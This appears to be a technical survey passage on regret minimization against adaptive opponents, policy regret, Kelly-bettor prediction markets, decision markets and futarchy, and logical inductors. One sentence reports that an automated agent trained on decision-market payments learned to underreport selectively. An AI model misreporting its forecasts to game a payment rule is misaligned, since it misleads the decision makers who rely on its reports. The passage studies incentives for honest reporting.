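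McMahan and Streeter state in *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that the expected regret of Exp4 over $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{T A \ln M}$ for $A$ actions and $M$ experts. The bound grows slowly with $M$ because each action tests every expert that recommended it. The bound is poor when there are many actions and few experts.

### The prisoner's dilemma

These bounds hold even against an opponent who adapts to the learner, but their guarantee is then of doubtful value. Ordinary regret compares the learner's loss with the loss another action would have incurred against the opponent's *observed* moves. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this comparison describes a peculiar situation in which the opponent reacts to the learner's actual moves while the learner secretly plays different ones.

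The prisoner's dilemma is the usual example. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and the agent receives

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 1 | 0.2 |

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the values 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. The other two values are illustrative. Defecting is better by 0.4 if the opponent cooperates and by 0.2 if it defects, but both players do better when both cooperate than when both defect.

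Let the opponent play *tit-for-tat*: it cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the agent's previous move. After 100 rounds, the results are

| Agent's strategy | Reward earned | Reward of always defecting against the observed moves | Ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Always defect | 20.8 | 20.8 | 0 |

The steady cooperator has a regret of 40 because defecting against the opponent's 100 cooperative moves would have earned 100 instead of 60. But tit-for-tat would not have cooperated 100 times with a defector. The defector has no regret, although cooperating throughout would have earned it 39.2 more.

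In this game an agent cannot have both low regret and a good reward. Each time it cooperates, its regret against always defecting grows by at least 0.2. If its regret per round goes to zero, it must cooperate more and more rarely, and tit-for-tat then does the same, so its average reward falls to 0.2. Exponential weights leads to this result, with or without bandit feedback, because it compares the two actions one round at a time. As Liu and colleagues note, two players who minimize ordinary regret also end up defecting against each other.

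Arora and colleagues observe that an algorithm could even achieve low regret by "cheating". It would look for an action that leads the opponent to make every option as bad as possible in the next round, and then repeat that action. The algorithm would do badly, but its regret would be low because everything it is compared with would do equally badly.

### Following one expert for longer

A natural repair is to let each expert act for long enough to see how the opponent responds. This is the idea behind the Strategic Experts Algorithm of de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. It proceeds in phases:

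1. In phase $i$, with probability $1/i$, pick an expert uniformly at random. Otherwise pick the expert with the highest average reward so far.
2. If this is the $n$th time that the expert has been picked, follow it for $n$ rounds.
3. Update that expert's average reward per round, counting only the rounds in which it was in control.

Suppose the experts are "always cooperate" and "always defect", and the opponent plays tit-for-tat. A phase of $n$ cooperative rounds that follows a defection earns 0 in the first round and 0.6 in each later round. A phase of $n$ defections that follows cooperation earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each later round. If phases last one round, defection looks better, with an average reward of 1 against 0 for cooperation. Cooperation looks better if they last four rounds (0.45 against 0.40) or ten (0.54 against 0.28). Since the phases keep getting longer, the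 algorithm learns to cooperate.

De Farias and Megiddo prove two guarantees. The first, which assumes nothing about the opponent, is that the algorithm's long-run average reward is at least as high as any expert's long-run average in the rounds that expert controlled. This guarantee is fairly weak on its own, because one expert's moves may have badly reduced the rewards that all the others could earn.

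Their other guarantee compares the algorithm with what the best expert would have earned on its own. It requires a *flexible* opponent, which in effect forgets the past. For each expert there must be a fixed value $\mu_e$ such that, whatever happened before, following the expert for $s$ more rounds gives an average reward whose expected distance from $\mu_e$ is at most $c/s^{\tau}$, for some constants $c$ and $\tau > 1/4$. Then, with probability one, the algorithm's long-run average reward is at least the highest $\mu_e$. Tit-for-tat is flexible towards both experts in the example because it remembers only one move.

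Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as de Farias and Megiddo show with a version of matching pennies in which the agent wins a round if the two players' coins show different sides. The opponent secretly picks a password of, say, 20 heads and tails, and tosses its coin fairly for the first 20 rounds. If the agent's first 20 moves match the password, the opponent shows tails from then on, and the agent can win every round by showing heads. Otherwise the opponent keeps tossing fairly. If each possible password has an expert that plays it and then shows heads, one of these experts would win every round after the twentieth. But the algorithm can only guess which one, with about one chance in a million of being right, and it gets only one try.

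The theorems give no rate of convergence. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004), by the same two researchers, analyses other ways of dividing time between exploring and exploiting.

### Every program as an expert

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, extend the approach to infinitely many experts and prove a convergence rate. Their experts can be all programs, with prior weight $2^{-\ell}$ for a program of $\ell$ bits, much as in Solomonoff's mixture. Here, though, the programs recommend actions and need not describe the world correctly.

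Importance weighting fails with infinitely many experts, because some have prior weights so small that their loss estimates would be enormous. Poland and Hutter deal with this by admitting the experts gradually, starting with those that have high prior weight. At each decision the algorithm explores with a probability that slowly decreases, drawing an admitted expert according to the prior weights and recording its importance-weighted loss. Otherwise it scores the experts, favoring low estimated loss and high prior weight, adds random noise to the scores, and follows the expert with the best result. The chosen expert then stays in control for a period, and these periods slowly get longer.

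For an expert of prior weight $w$, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{1}{w}\right)^{22} + T^{9/10} \ln \frac{1}{w}.$$

The regret per round therefore goes to zero, but cutting the second term tenfold takes ten billion times as many rounds. The exponent 9/10 can be brought close to 2/3, but the bound then has a higher power of $1/w$. With the parameters behind this bound, periods first reach two rounds at the 65,536th period and three rounds at about the 43 millionth. An expert of prior weight 1/8 joins only in period $2^{48}$, about 281 trillion. Poland and Hutter think their bounds are irrelevant in practice except for small classes of experts, and they doubt that the algorithm would learn quickly in most cases.

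Limiting each program's running time makes the algorithm computable, which is an advantage over Solomonoff's predictor. The limit can grow as fast as $2^t$ in period $t$, and the algorithm still has low regret against every strategy that keeps to it.

This regret bound assumes nothing about the opponent's memory, because regret is calculated from the experts' losses on the history that actually occurred. Poland and Hutter use an environment they call "heaven and hell" to show that an agent can have low regret and still do badly. One action brings no loss as long as the agent has never taken the other, and taking the other even once brings the maximum loss in every later round. An agent that experiments will eventually take the other action, after which both experts do equally badly, so the agent has almost no regret.

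The bound is informative about what the agent could have achieved only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Poland and Hutter prove that the algorithm becomes optimal in the long run if the environment is a Markov decision process (one in which the next state depends only on the current state and action) and some computable strategy can reach an optimal course of states within a fixed number of steps. The number must be fixed. If escaping hell at time $t$ requires behaving well for $t$ steps in a row, the algorithm almost surely ends up staying in hell, because it explores too often to behave well for that long.

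Poland and Hutter also ran simulations of "chicken", a game in which each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, and mutual defection is worst for both. Against a stubborn opponent, which cooperates only after a fixed number of defections, the algorithm learned to defect, however large that number was. Against AIXI, which learned faster, it settled for cooperating while AIXI defected. But AIXI did not learn to defect against the stubborn opponents. Poland and Hutter take this as a reason to doubt that any balance between exploring and exploiting is best in every environment.

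### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues changed the measure itself. Let $f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ as a function of all the learner's actions up to then. If the learner plays $X_1, X_2, \dots$, its *policy regret* against constant actions is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_t) \;-\; \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y, \dots, y).$$

The second sum is what the learner would have lost by playing $y$ from the start, with the opponent reacting to that. In the 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, the cooperator's policy regret is 0 and the defector's is 39.2. One question in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) is whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, and the cooperator is a case where it does not.

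No algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against an opponent with unlimited memory. If there are two actions, any learner must choose one of them, $a$, in the first round with probability at least 1/2. The opponent can impose a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner started with $a$, and no loss otherwise. The learner's expected loss is then at least $(T-1)/2$, while always playing the other action would have led to no loss. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because its action in a round never affects its loss in that round.

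The situation improves if the loss depends only on the current action and the previous $m$. Arora and colleagues take any bandit algorithm, repeat each action it chooses for a batch of $b$ rounds, and report only the average loss of the batch back to it. If the original algorithm has ordinary regret of at most $R(J)$ after $J$ rounds, then for $b > m$ the policy regret is at most

$$b\, R(T/b) + \frac{Tm}{b} + b.$$

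The middle term covers the first $m$ rounds of each batch, when the opponent may still be reacting to earlier actions. With Exp3, the version of Exp4 without separate experts, the best batch size makes the total grow like $T^{2/3}$.

For the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, $m = 1$. Over a million rounds, the bound on policy regret is lowest with batches of about 74 rounds. It is then about 40,400, or 0.04 a round, so the learner's expected average reward is at least about 0.56. Low ordinary regret would push that average towards 0.2.

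### How much an opponent must forget

An opponent with a short memory can still punish a single defection forever. Suppose it cooperates only if *both* players cooperated in the previous round. If the agent defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, and its own defections then keep it defecting in every later round. Liu and colleagues show that when an opponent carries information forward through its own moves like this, low regret can be impossible even if its memory is only one round long.

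They propose *repeated policy regret*, which compares the learner with strategies that may respond to the history and change over time, instead of only with constant actions. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure and earn 0.6 a round. Liu and colleagues prove that low regret is possible only if the strategies in the comparison change slowly and neither they nor the opponents have perfect memory.

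The main condition requires a player's memory to fade exponentially. If two histories agree on the last $L$ rounds, the player's probabilities of taking any given action after them must have a ratio of at least $1 - \gamma^{L+1}$, for some constant $\gamma < 1$. Strict tit-for-tat violates this condition because the agent's last move can change tit-for-tat's probability of cooperating from 0 to 1. A version that errs with some small probability satisfies it with $\gamma$ close to 1.

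Low regret is achievable under this condition if the comparison strategies change slowly, but the general algorithm needs a solver for non-convex optimization problems, which may be intractable. Liu and colleagues also give a practical algorithm for a weaker measure that considers changing the strategy in one round at a time. In experiments on games such as the stag hunt, where two players gain most by cooperating but each can play safe alone, minimizing their measures can lead to more cooperation and higher rewards.

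The theorem for the practical algorithm requires $\gamma \leq 1/8$ when there are two players. A player's probability of cooperating can then differ by at most 1/15 between any two histories, so neither the learner nor the strategies it is compared with can play anything like tit-for-tat.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves that policy regret can be kept to $\sqrt{T}$ growth, up to logarithmic factors, in games whose state the learner cannot see directly, and that no algorithm can improve on this growth. The opponent's strategy in each episode may depend on the learner's last $m$ policies, but it must change smoothly with them, and the learner's observations must reveal enough about the hidden state. An extension covers opponents whose memory never ends but fades geometrically.

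Like the earlier methods, Arora's algorithm keeps to one policy for long stretches. It adopts the policy that looks best under the most favourable model still consistent with the data, follows it for up to twice the previous limit, and stops early if the data refute the model. The faster rate depends on the learner's class of models containing the true world and the opponent's true way of responding, an assumption that expert advice was meant to avoid.

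## Betting markets whose prices are Bayesian mixtures

Expert algorithms need a central procedure that stores every expert's weight and updates it each round. A betting market can produce the same updates through trade alone. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise. A contract's price, between 0 and 1, serves as a forecast of the event. If the traders size their bets by a rule called Kelly betting, their shares of the total wealth change exactly as the weights of a Bayesian mixture do, and the price equals the mixture's forecast.

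### Kelly betting

Suppose a bettor believes that an event has probability $p$, and a "yes" contract, which pays 1 if the event happens, costs $q$. A "no" contract, which pays 1 if it doesn't, then costs $1-q$. One contract of each kind costs 1 and returns 1 either way, so holding both is the same as holding cash. We can therefore describe any bet as spending a fraction $b$ of the bettor's wealth on "yes" and the remaining $1-b$ on "no". The bet multiplies wealth by $b/q$ if the event happens and by $(1-b)/(1-q)$ if it doesn't.

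When $p > q$, spending everything on "yes" maximizes expected wealth, but in a long series of such bets the first loss leaves the bettor with nothing. Kelly's rule instead maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which changes by

$$p \ln\frac{b}{q} + (1-p) \ln\frac{1-b}{1-q}.$$

The derivative with respect to $b$ is $p/b - (1-p)/(1-b)$, which is zero at $b = p$. The bettor splits their wealth in proportion to their own probabilities, whatever the price, and the bet multiplies wealth by

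$$\frac{p}{q} \;\text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\text{ if it does not.}$$

After we convert matching "yes" and "no" contracts back into cash, a Kelly bettor whose belief $p$ exceeds the price $q$ has staked a fraction $(p-q)/(1-q)$ of their wealth on the event. With a belief of 0.8 and a price of 0.5, the bettor stakes 60% of their wealth and ends with 1.6 times their initial wealth if the event happens and 0.4 times if it doesn't. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) notes that in the long run a Kelly bettor becomes richer, with probability one, than an otherwise identical bettor who follows a different rule.

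### The price as a mixture

Now let several Kelly bettors trade with each other. Bettor $i$ has belief $p_i$ and a share $w_i$ of the total wealth. Trade only moves money between bettors, so their shares must still add up to one after the event happens:

$$\sum_i w_i \frac{p_i}{q} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \sum_i w_i\, p_i.$$

The same price balances the accounts if the event doesn't happen. So the price is the bettors' average belief, weighted by wealth. If the event happens, bettor $i$ ends up with the share $w_i p_i / \sum_j w_j p_j$ of the total wealth, which is the posterior weight Bayes' rule gives a hypothesis with prior weight $w_i$ that assigned the event probability $p_i$.

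We can check this on the three coins from the first section. Three bettors start with equal wealth and believe the chance of a 1 is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The data are again 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Symbol | Price of a 1 beforehand | Each bettor's wealth is multiplied by | Wealth shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.40, 1.00, 1.60 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.32, 0.81, 1.29 | 0.04, 0.27, 0.69 |
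| 0 | 0.694 | 2.61, 1.63, 0.65 | 0.11, 0.44, 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.33, 0.83, 1.33 | 0.04, 0.36, 0.60 |

The wealth shares equal the posterior weights of the coins, and the next price equals the mixture's forecast, 0.668. The middle bettor doesn't trade in the first round, because the price equals their belief. In the second round the price is 0.62, so they bet 19% of their wealth that the outcome won't be a 1, although their belief hasn't changed.

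The regret bound also has a simple financial meaning. If $L$ is the total logarithmic loss of the prices and $L_i$ that of bettor $i$'s beliefs, the bets multiply this bettor's wealth by $e^{L - L_i}$ in total. Nobody can own more than all the money, so $w_i e^{L-L_i} \leq 1$, and therefore

$$L \leq L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

This is the earlier bound for Bayesian mixtures. In the example, the third bettor's wealth grew by a factor of 1.79, whose logarithm is 0.58, the excess loss from the first section.

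Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and fixed random beliefs, who bet repeatedly on an event with probability 1/2. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event. In one run the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the bettors with beliefs near 2/3 were then the richest. The distribution of wealth matched the Bayesian posterior for a coin of unknown bias, even though none of the bettors changed their beliefs.

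### Smaller stakes

Many gamblers stake only a fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly amount, because full Kelly betting makes wealth swing widely. If the event happens, this multiplies their wealth by

$$1 - \lambda + \lambda \frac{p}{q} = \frac{\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q}{q}.$$

They therefore bet exactly like full Kelly bettors whose belief is a compromise between the original belief and the market price. This can be sensible. In the online prediction contest ProbabilitySports, for example, the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of participants.

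If everyone uses the same $\lambda$, the price is still the wealth-weighted average of the original beliefs, but wealth shifts between bettors more slowly. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the third bettor's wealth grows by a factor of 1.12 in the first round instead of 1.6. If bettors use different fractions, the price weights each bettor's belief by their wealth times their $\lambda$.

In a simulation with $\lambda = 0.2$, the price kept fluctuating while the observed frequency settled near 1/2. The price behaved like a frequency that counts each result 4% less with every round. Beygelzimer and colleagues tuned the 4% figure by hand, and they have no exact formula for how wealth is distributed among the bettors. But the volatility can't last forever if one bettor's belief is right. Since $\ln(1 - \lambda + \lambda x) \geq \lambda \ln x$, the earlier argument still shows that the price's loss exceeds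 bettor $i$'s by at most $\ln(1/w_i)/\lambda$, which is five times the original bound when $\lambda = 0.2$.

These results assume that bettors ignore their own effect on the price, which is least plausible for very rich bettors, or "whales". *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates markets with whales and finds that they can distort the price temporarily. For Kelly bettors, initial wealth is a prior, so a whale with a poor forecast is like a bad hypothesis with a high prior weight. If everyone else together holds only 1% of the money, the price's total log loss is at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 higher than it would be without the whale. The paper also warns that a distorted election price could influence the election itself. When a market is used to make decisions, its prices affect outcomes by design.

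### One market for each action

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999 and later called their use in government "futarchy". An organizer opens one prediction market for each available action, and traders bet on what will happen if the decision maker takes that action. When trading ends, the decision maker compares the prices and chooses an action. The organizer then cancels all bets in the other markets and refunds the traders.

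At most one of these markets pays out, so a bettor can stake their whole wealth in each of them. If a Kelly bettor cannot influence the choice of action and learns nothing from it, the possibility of cancellation doesn't change their stake, because a cancelled bet leaves their wealth unchanged. The price in each market is then the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' beliefs about that action's outcome, and the outcome of the chosen action updates the wealth shares by Bayes' rule. This is a mixture of environments, in which choosing an action does not itself change the weights.

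If the decision maker always takes the action with the highest price, a price that is wrongly low may never recover. For example, the two levers from the first section might each pay either 1 or nothing. A pessimist with three quarters of the wealth believes that lever B pays with probability 0.1, and an optimist with the remaining quarter believes 0.9. Both believe that lever A pays with probability 0.5, so A's price is 0.5 and B's is 0.3. The decision maker pulls A and the organizer cancels the bets on B, so B's price is still 0.3 in the next round, even if the optimist is right. A single successful pull of B would raise the optimist's share of the wealth to 0.75 and B's price to 0.7. But the optimist can't get B pulled, because even spending all their money on B would raise its price only to 0.325, which is still below A's.

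### Reasons to distort a price

Traders who can change the decision may profit from misleading the decision maker. The main results on this problem concern markets in which traders take turns replacing the current forecast. The organizer pays each trader the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. One suitable score is $1 - 2u^2$, where $u$ is the forecast probability of the outcome that did not occur. A trader who moves the forecast from $r$ to their own belief $p$ expects to earn $2(p-r)^2$, and would expect to earn less from any other forecast.

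In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. The last trader believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If this trader reports honestly, the manager hires B and the organizer cancels A's market. The trader earns nothing, because the forecast for B was already correct.

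Suppose the trader instead raises A to 70% and lowers B to 50%. The manager hires A, and the organizer cancels B's market, where the forecast is false. The trader expects to earn 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 from the correction to A, and the manager gets a developer with a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of one with an 80% chance. The trader doesn't care who gets the job, and profits only because the market pays for correcting A's forecast if the manager hires A.

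Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in 2010. They proved that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule of this kind makes honest reporting the best strategy for every trader. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still cites their result as a reason it is hard to base real decisions on markets.

Automated traders can also learn such strategies. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) trained a single agent on the payments from a decision market that always took the action with the best forecast. In most simulations the agent learned to make reports similar to those it would make if honesty were rewarded, but from some starting points it learned to underreport selectively.

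### Paying for unlikely actions

Chen and colleagues restore honest incentives by having the decision maker choose at random, with a positive probability for every action. If the decision maker takes action $a$ with probability $d_a$, the organizer divides the payments in that action's market by $d_a$. A trader's expected payment for a forecast about $a$ is then

$$d_a \times \frac{1}{d_a} \times (\text{expected score}) = \text{expected score}.$$

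The probability cancels, so traders expect the same payments as if the organizer ran a separate prediction market for each action and every market paid out. They gain nothing by influencing the choice. Bandit algorithms use the same importance weighting.

Suppose the manager hires B with probability 99% and A with probability 1%. Without the correction, moving A's forecast from 60% to 70% would earn the trader 0.14 if the manager hires A and A finishes on time, and cost 0.26 if A is hired and finishes late. With the correction, the organizer multiplies both payments by 100, so the trader wins 14 or loses 26. A trader who believes A has a 70% chance of finishing on time expects to gain 0.7 × 14 − 0.3 × 26 = 2 if the manager hires A. Before the draw, the expected gain is 0.02, the same as it would be without the correction if A were certain to be hired. Lowering B's forecast from 80% to 50%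 now costs 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 in expectation, so the manipulation is no longer profitable.

Every action must have a positive probability. If an action has zero probability, two traders who disagree only about that action expect the same payment for any given forecast. The same forecast is then best for both, so reporting their true beliefs can't be the uniquely best choice for both traders.

The scheme's drawback is that it occasionally requires large payments. Before trading starts, the organizer's maximum loss in A's market is 72, compared with 0.72 without the correction. Traders must also be able to cover losses a hundred times as large. If A's chance fell to 0.1%, the organizer's maximum loss would be 720, and it grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

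A decision maker with a limited budget can wait to see the final forecasts before setting the probability of each action. An action's minimum probability is the largest payment its final forecast might require before the correction, divided by the budget. In the example, the manager can set A's probability as low as 0.14/14 = 1% with a budget of 14, but no lower than 0.14/2 = 7% with a budget of 2. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that traders need not know the exact probabilities in advance, as long as they know that every action has some chance of being chosen.

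The decision maker must also be willing to follow the draw, even when it selects an action that everyone expects to be worse. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would really hire the slower developer. If some actions cause permanent harm, as in Poland and Hutter's "heaven and hell", a 1% chance of choosing one in every round will almost certainly lead to disaster eventually. Random choice is easier to accept when no option is dangerous. *Replication Markets* (2020) considers markets that forecast whether scientific studies will replicate, when there is only enough money to test a few. If every study has a 5% chance of being tested, the organizer multiplies the payments for each tested study by 20.

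The theorem also assumes that traders maximize expected money and consider only their current forecast. It therefore doesn't cover Kelly bettors, who would care about the size of the payments, or traders who mislead others to profit from correcting them later.

A decision maker who consults only one expert can avoid random choice by asking for a recommendation and paying the expert a percentage of the resulting profit, so that the expert also wants the most profitable action. The 2014 paper proves that such schemes work for a broad class of preferences, including those of anyone who maximizes expected value. How to divide the credit among several experts remained an open question.

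### Correlation and cause

A public dispute about futarchy in 2025 raised another objection. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues that in a conditional price, the decision counts as evidence about the world, not as an intervention. For example, firing a chief executive may reveal that the company's board has other plans that would hurt the share price. Traders will therefore expect a low price after a firing, even if they think replacing the executive would help.

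Dynomight also argues that the problem remains when the market alone makes the decision. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is heads. The organizer will flip the coin with the higher price, pay 1 on its contracts if it lands heads, and cancel the other market. If traders will learn which way B lands before the market closes, they should pay much more than 0.59 for a B contract now. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay 1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund.

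The software developer Bolton Bailey tried this in a real market. The organizer revealed the truth about B one day before the market closed. Traders priced B far above A before the announcement, as Dynomight had predicted, but by the close the prices reflected the true chances.

Dynomight then proposed a version in which the error can last until the decision. On each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer settles the markets immediately, and an equal chance that they reveal the truth about B. While B has the higher price, an immediate settlement gives its contract an expected payoff of 0.59. If the announcement comes first, the buyer either wins or gets a refund. The price $U$ at which the buyer breaks even satisfies

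$$\tfrac12 (0.59 - U) + \tfrac12 \times 0.59\,(1 - U) = 0,$$

which gives $U = 0.74$. That is above 0.60, so if the settlement comes first, the organizer flips the worse coin.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are biased in both versions, but attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. He recommends letting people with the decision maker's information trade, and announcing the time of the decision just before it happens. If the right time to decide is uncertain, each round of trading can include waiting as an option. He also agrees that random decisions remove the bias.

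Hanson's remedies address the coin examples, where the bias comes from information that traders expect to arrive later. They don't fully address the example of the two developers, in which the manager decides immediately after the last trade and no new information arrives. If there is time, another trader could earn an expected 0.18 by restoring B's forecast to 80%, but no one can correct the last trade. Dynomight also proves that no payment rule can fix the problem as long as the organizer refunds all bets on rejected actions. Like Chen and colleagues' argument, the proof compares two beliefs that differ only about what would happen in the cancelled cases.

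Organizations have begun to use decision markets with real money. Most of the recent examples are *DAOs*, groups that manage shared funds through rules written in software. BTC-ECHO's *Der META-Token im Investment-Check* describes MetaDAO, a platform launched in 2023. Traders there price a project's token in two markets, one conditional on a proposal passing and the other on it failing. The software carries out the proposal if the price is higher in the first market. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, from October 2026, reports that decision markets govern $50.5 million across 22 DAOs.

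MetaDAO's rule is deterministic, so Othman and Sandholm's objection applies to it. A forum post, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, describes ways a proposal's author can push the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating corresponding value for token owners. It concludes that, for now, such markets need human reviewers to screen proposals.

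## Logical inductors and beliefs about actions not taken

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a prediction market where traders bet on mathematical sentences, such as "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" or "this program prints 0 on input 32". Calculation settles these bets, whereas bets in an ordinary prediction market are settled by observing events. An agent that predicts its own actions faces the same kind of question as these traders. Its next action already follows from its code, and it is uncertain only because it has not finished the calculation.

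Standard probability theory does not allow such uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A *logical inductor* may be wrong about the digit for a while, but no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited money from its mistakes.

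### The criterion

On each day $n$, the reasoner posts a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\phi$. A share in $\phi$ is worth 1 if $\phi$ is true and 0 if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell at the posted prices. A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of theorems. On day $n$, the list might contain every sentence that has a proof of at most $n$ characters from the Peano axioms of arithmetic.

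A *trader* is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, as a function of the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day $n$ is at most some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$. The function must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Some shares never pay out because the deductive process never settles their sentences, so the criterion uses the value of a trader's holdings in every *plausible world*. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence, follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

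Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The most it can lose before the theorem appears on the list is the fixed sum it has spent by then. Afterwards it gains 0.50 a day forever, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is a theorem but neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ is. Ten shares of $\phi$ at 0.20 and ten of $\psi$ at 0.30 cost 5 in total and are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

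### Setting prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm that computes one:

1. List all efficiently computable traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day. Trader $k$ joins on day $k$.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets $b = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and scale down each copy's trades so that it can't lose more than $b$ in any plausible world.
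3. Combine all the copies into one *trading firm*, multiplying the trades of trader $k$'s copy with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$.
4. Choose the prices for day $n$ so that the firm's trades that day gain at most $2^{-n}$ in any world.

The weights keep the firm's total loss small:

$$\sum_{k} 2^{-k} \sum_{b} b\, 2^{-b} = 1 \times 2 = 2.$$

Suppose trader $k$ could exploit the market without ever losing as much as $b$. Its copy with budget $b$ would make the same trades. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most 2 in total on the other copies, so it would exploit the market too. But step 4 limits the firm's total gain to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which never exceeds 1. So no trader on the list exploits the market.

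In step 4, the firm's trades depend on the prices and the prices depend on the trades. Suitable prices exist by a fixed-point argument. Suppose an adjustment raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0, so it can't make money. For example, if the firm wants $1 - 2p$ shares of a single sentence at price $p$, the adjustment turns $p$ into $1 - p$. The fixed point is 1/2, where the firm doesn't trade.

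The algorithm searches through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one close enough to a fixed point. This is why step 4 allows a gain of $2^{-n}$ instead of none.

### What logical inductors learn

Most proofs about what logical inductors learn rely on the idea that if prices kept failing to reflect a pattern, some trader would profit from it. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each $n$, one could prove the sentence "the program's output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program, though this might take centuries. The price of that sentence on day $n$ still approaches 1 as $n$ grows, because otherwise a trader could keep buying these sentences at low prices and profit when they are proved.

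Other sentences have no pattern that a trader could use. One example is the claim that the $A(n)$th digit of pi is a 7, where $A$ grows so fast that no trader can calculate the digit in time. (A trader can calculate the $n$th digit by day $n$, so a logical inductor learns those digits exactly.) If no efficient rule picks out claims that are true more or less often than one time in ten, the price of the $n$th claim on day $n$ approaches 0.10. If the price kept dropping to 0.08, a trader could buy on those days and receive 0.10 per share on average. Each claim's price still moves to 0 or 1 once the deductive process settles it.

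Logical inductors also trust their own future prices. Roughly,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

For example, a conjecture's price might be 0.30 today, but its probability conditional on next month's price exceeding 0.95 is still at least about 0.95. Today's price also approximates the expected future price, since a trader could exploit any predictable rise by buying early.

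An inductor's prices are the output of a program, so some sentences refer to them. Let $\chi_n$ be a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day $n$ is below 0.80. If the price is noticeably lower, a share of $\chi_n$ pays 1 and traders buy it. If the price is noticeably higher, the share pays nothing and traders sell it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ converges to 0.80. The price gets so close to 0.80 that traders can't tell which side it will fall on, and to them the sentence looks 80% likely to be true. The continuity requirement makes this possible, because without it a trader could buy at every price below 0.80 and sell at every other price, leaving no price at which the market could settle.

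The self-trust theorem also has to handle sentences that refer to their own prices. Suppose $\phi$ is true if and only if its price next month is below 0.50. If that price is 0.50 or more, $\phi$ is false, so an inductor given this condition should not trust the future price. The theorem therefore uses a slightly blurred threshold. The inductor gives $\phi$ a probability of about 0.50 given only that the future price will be extremely close to 0.50.

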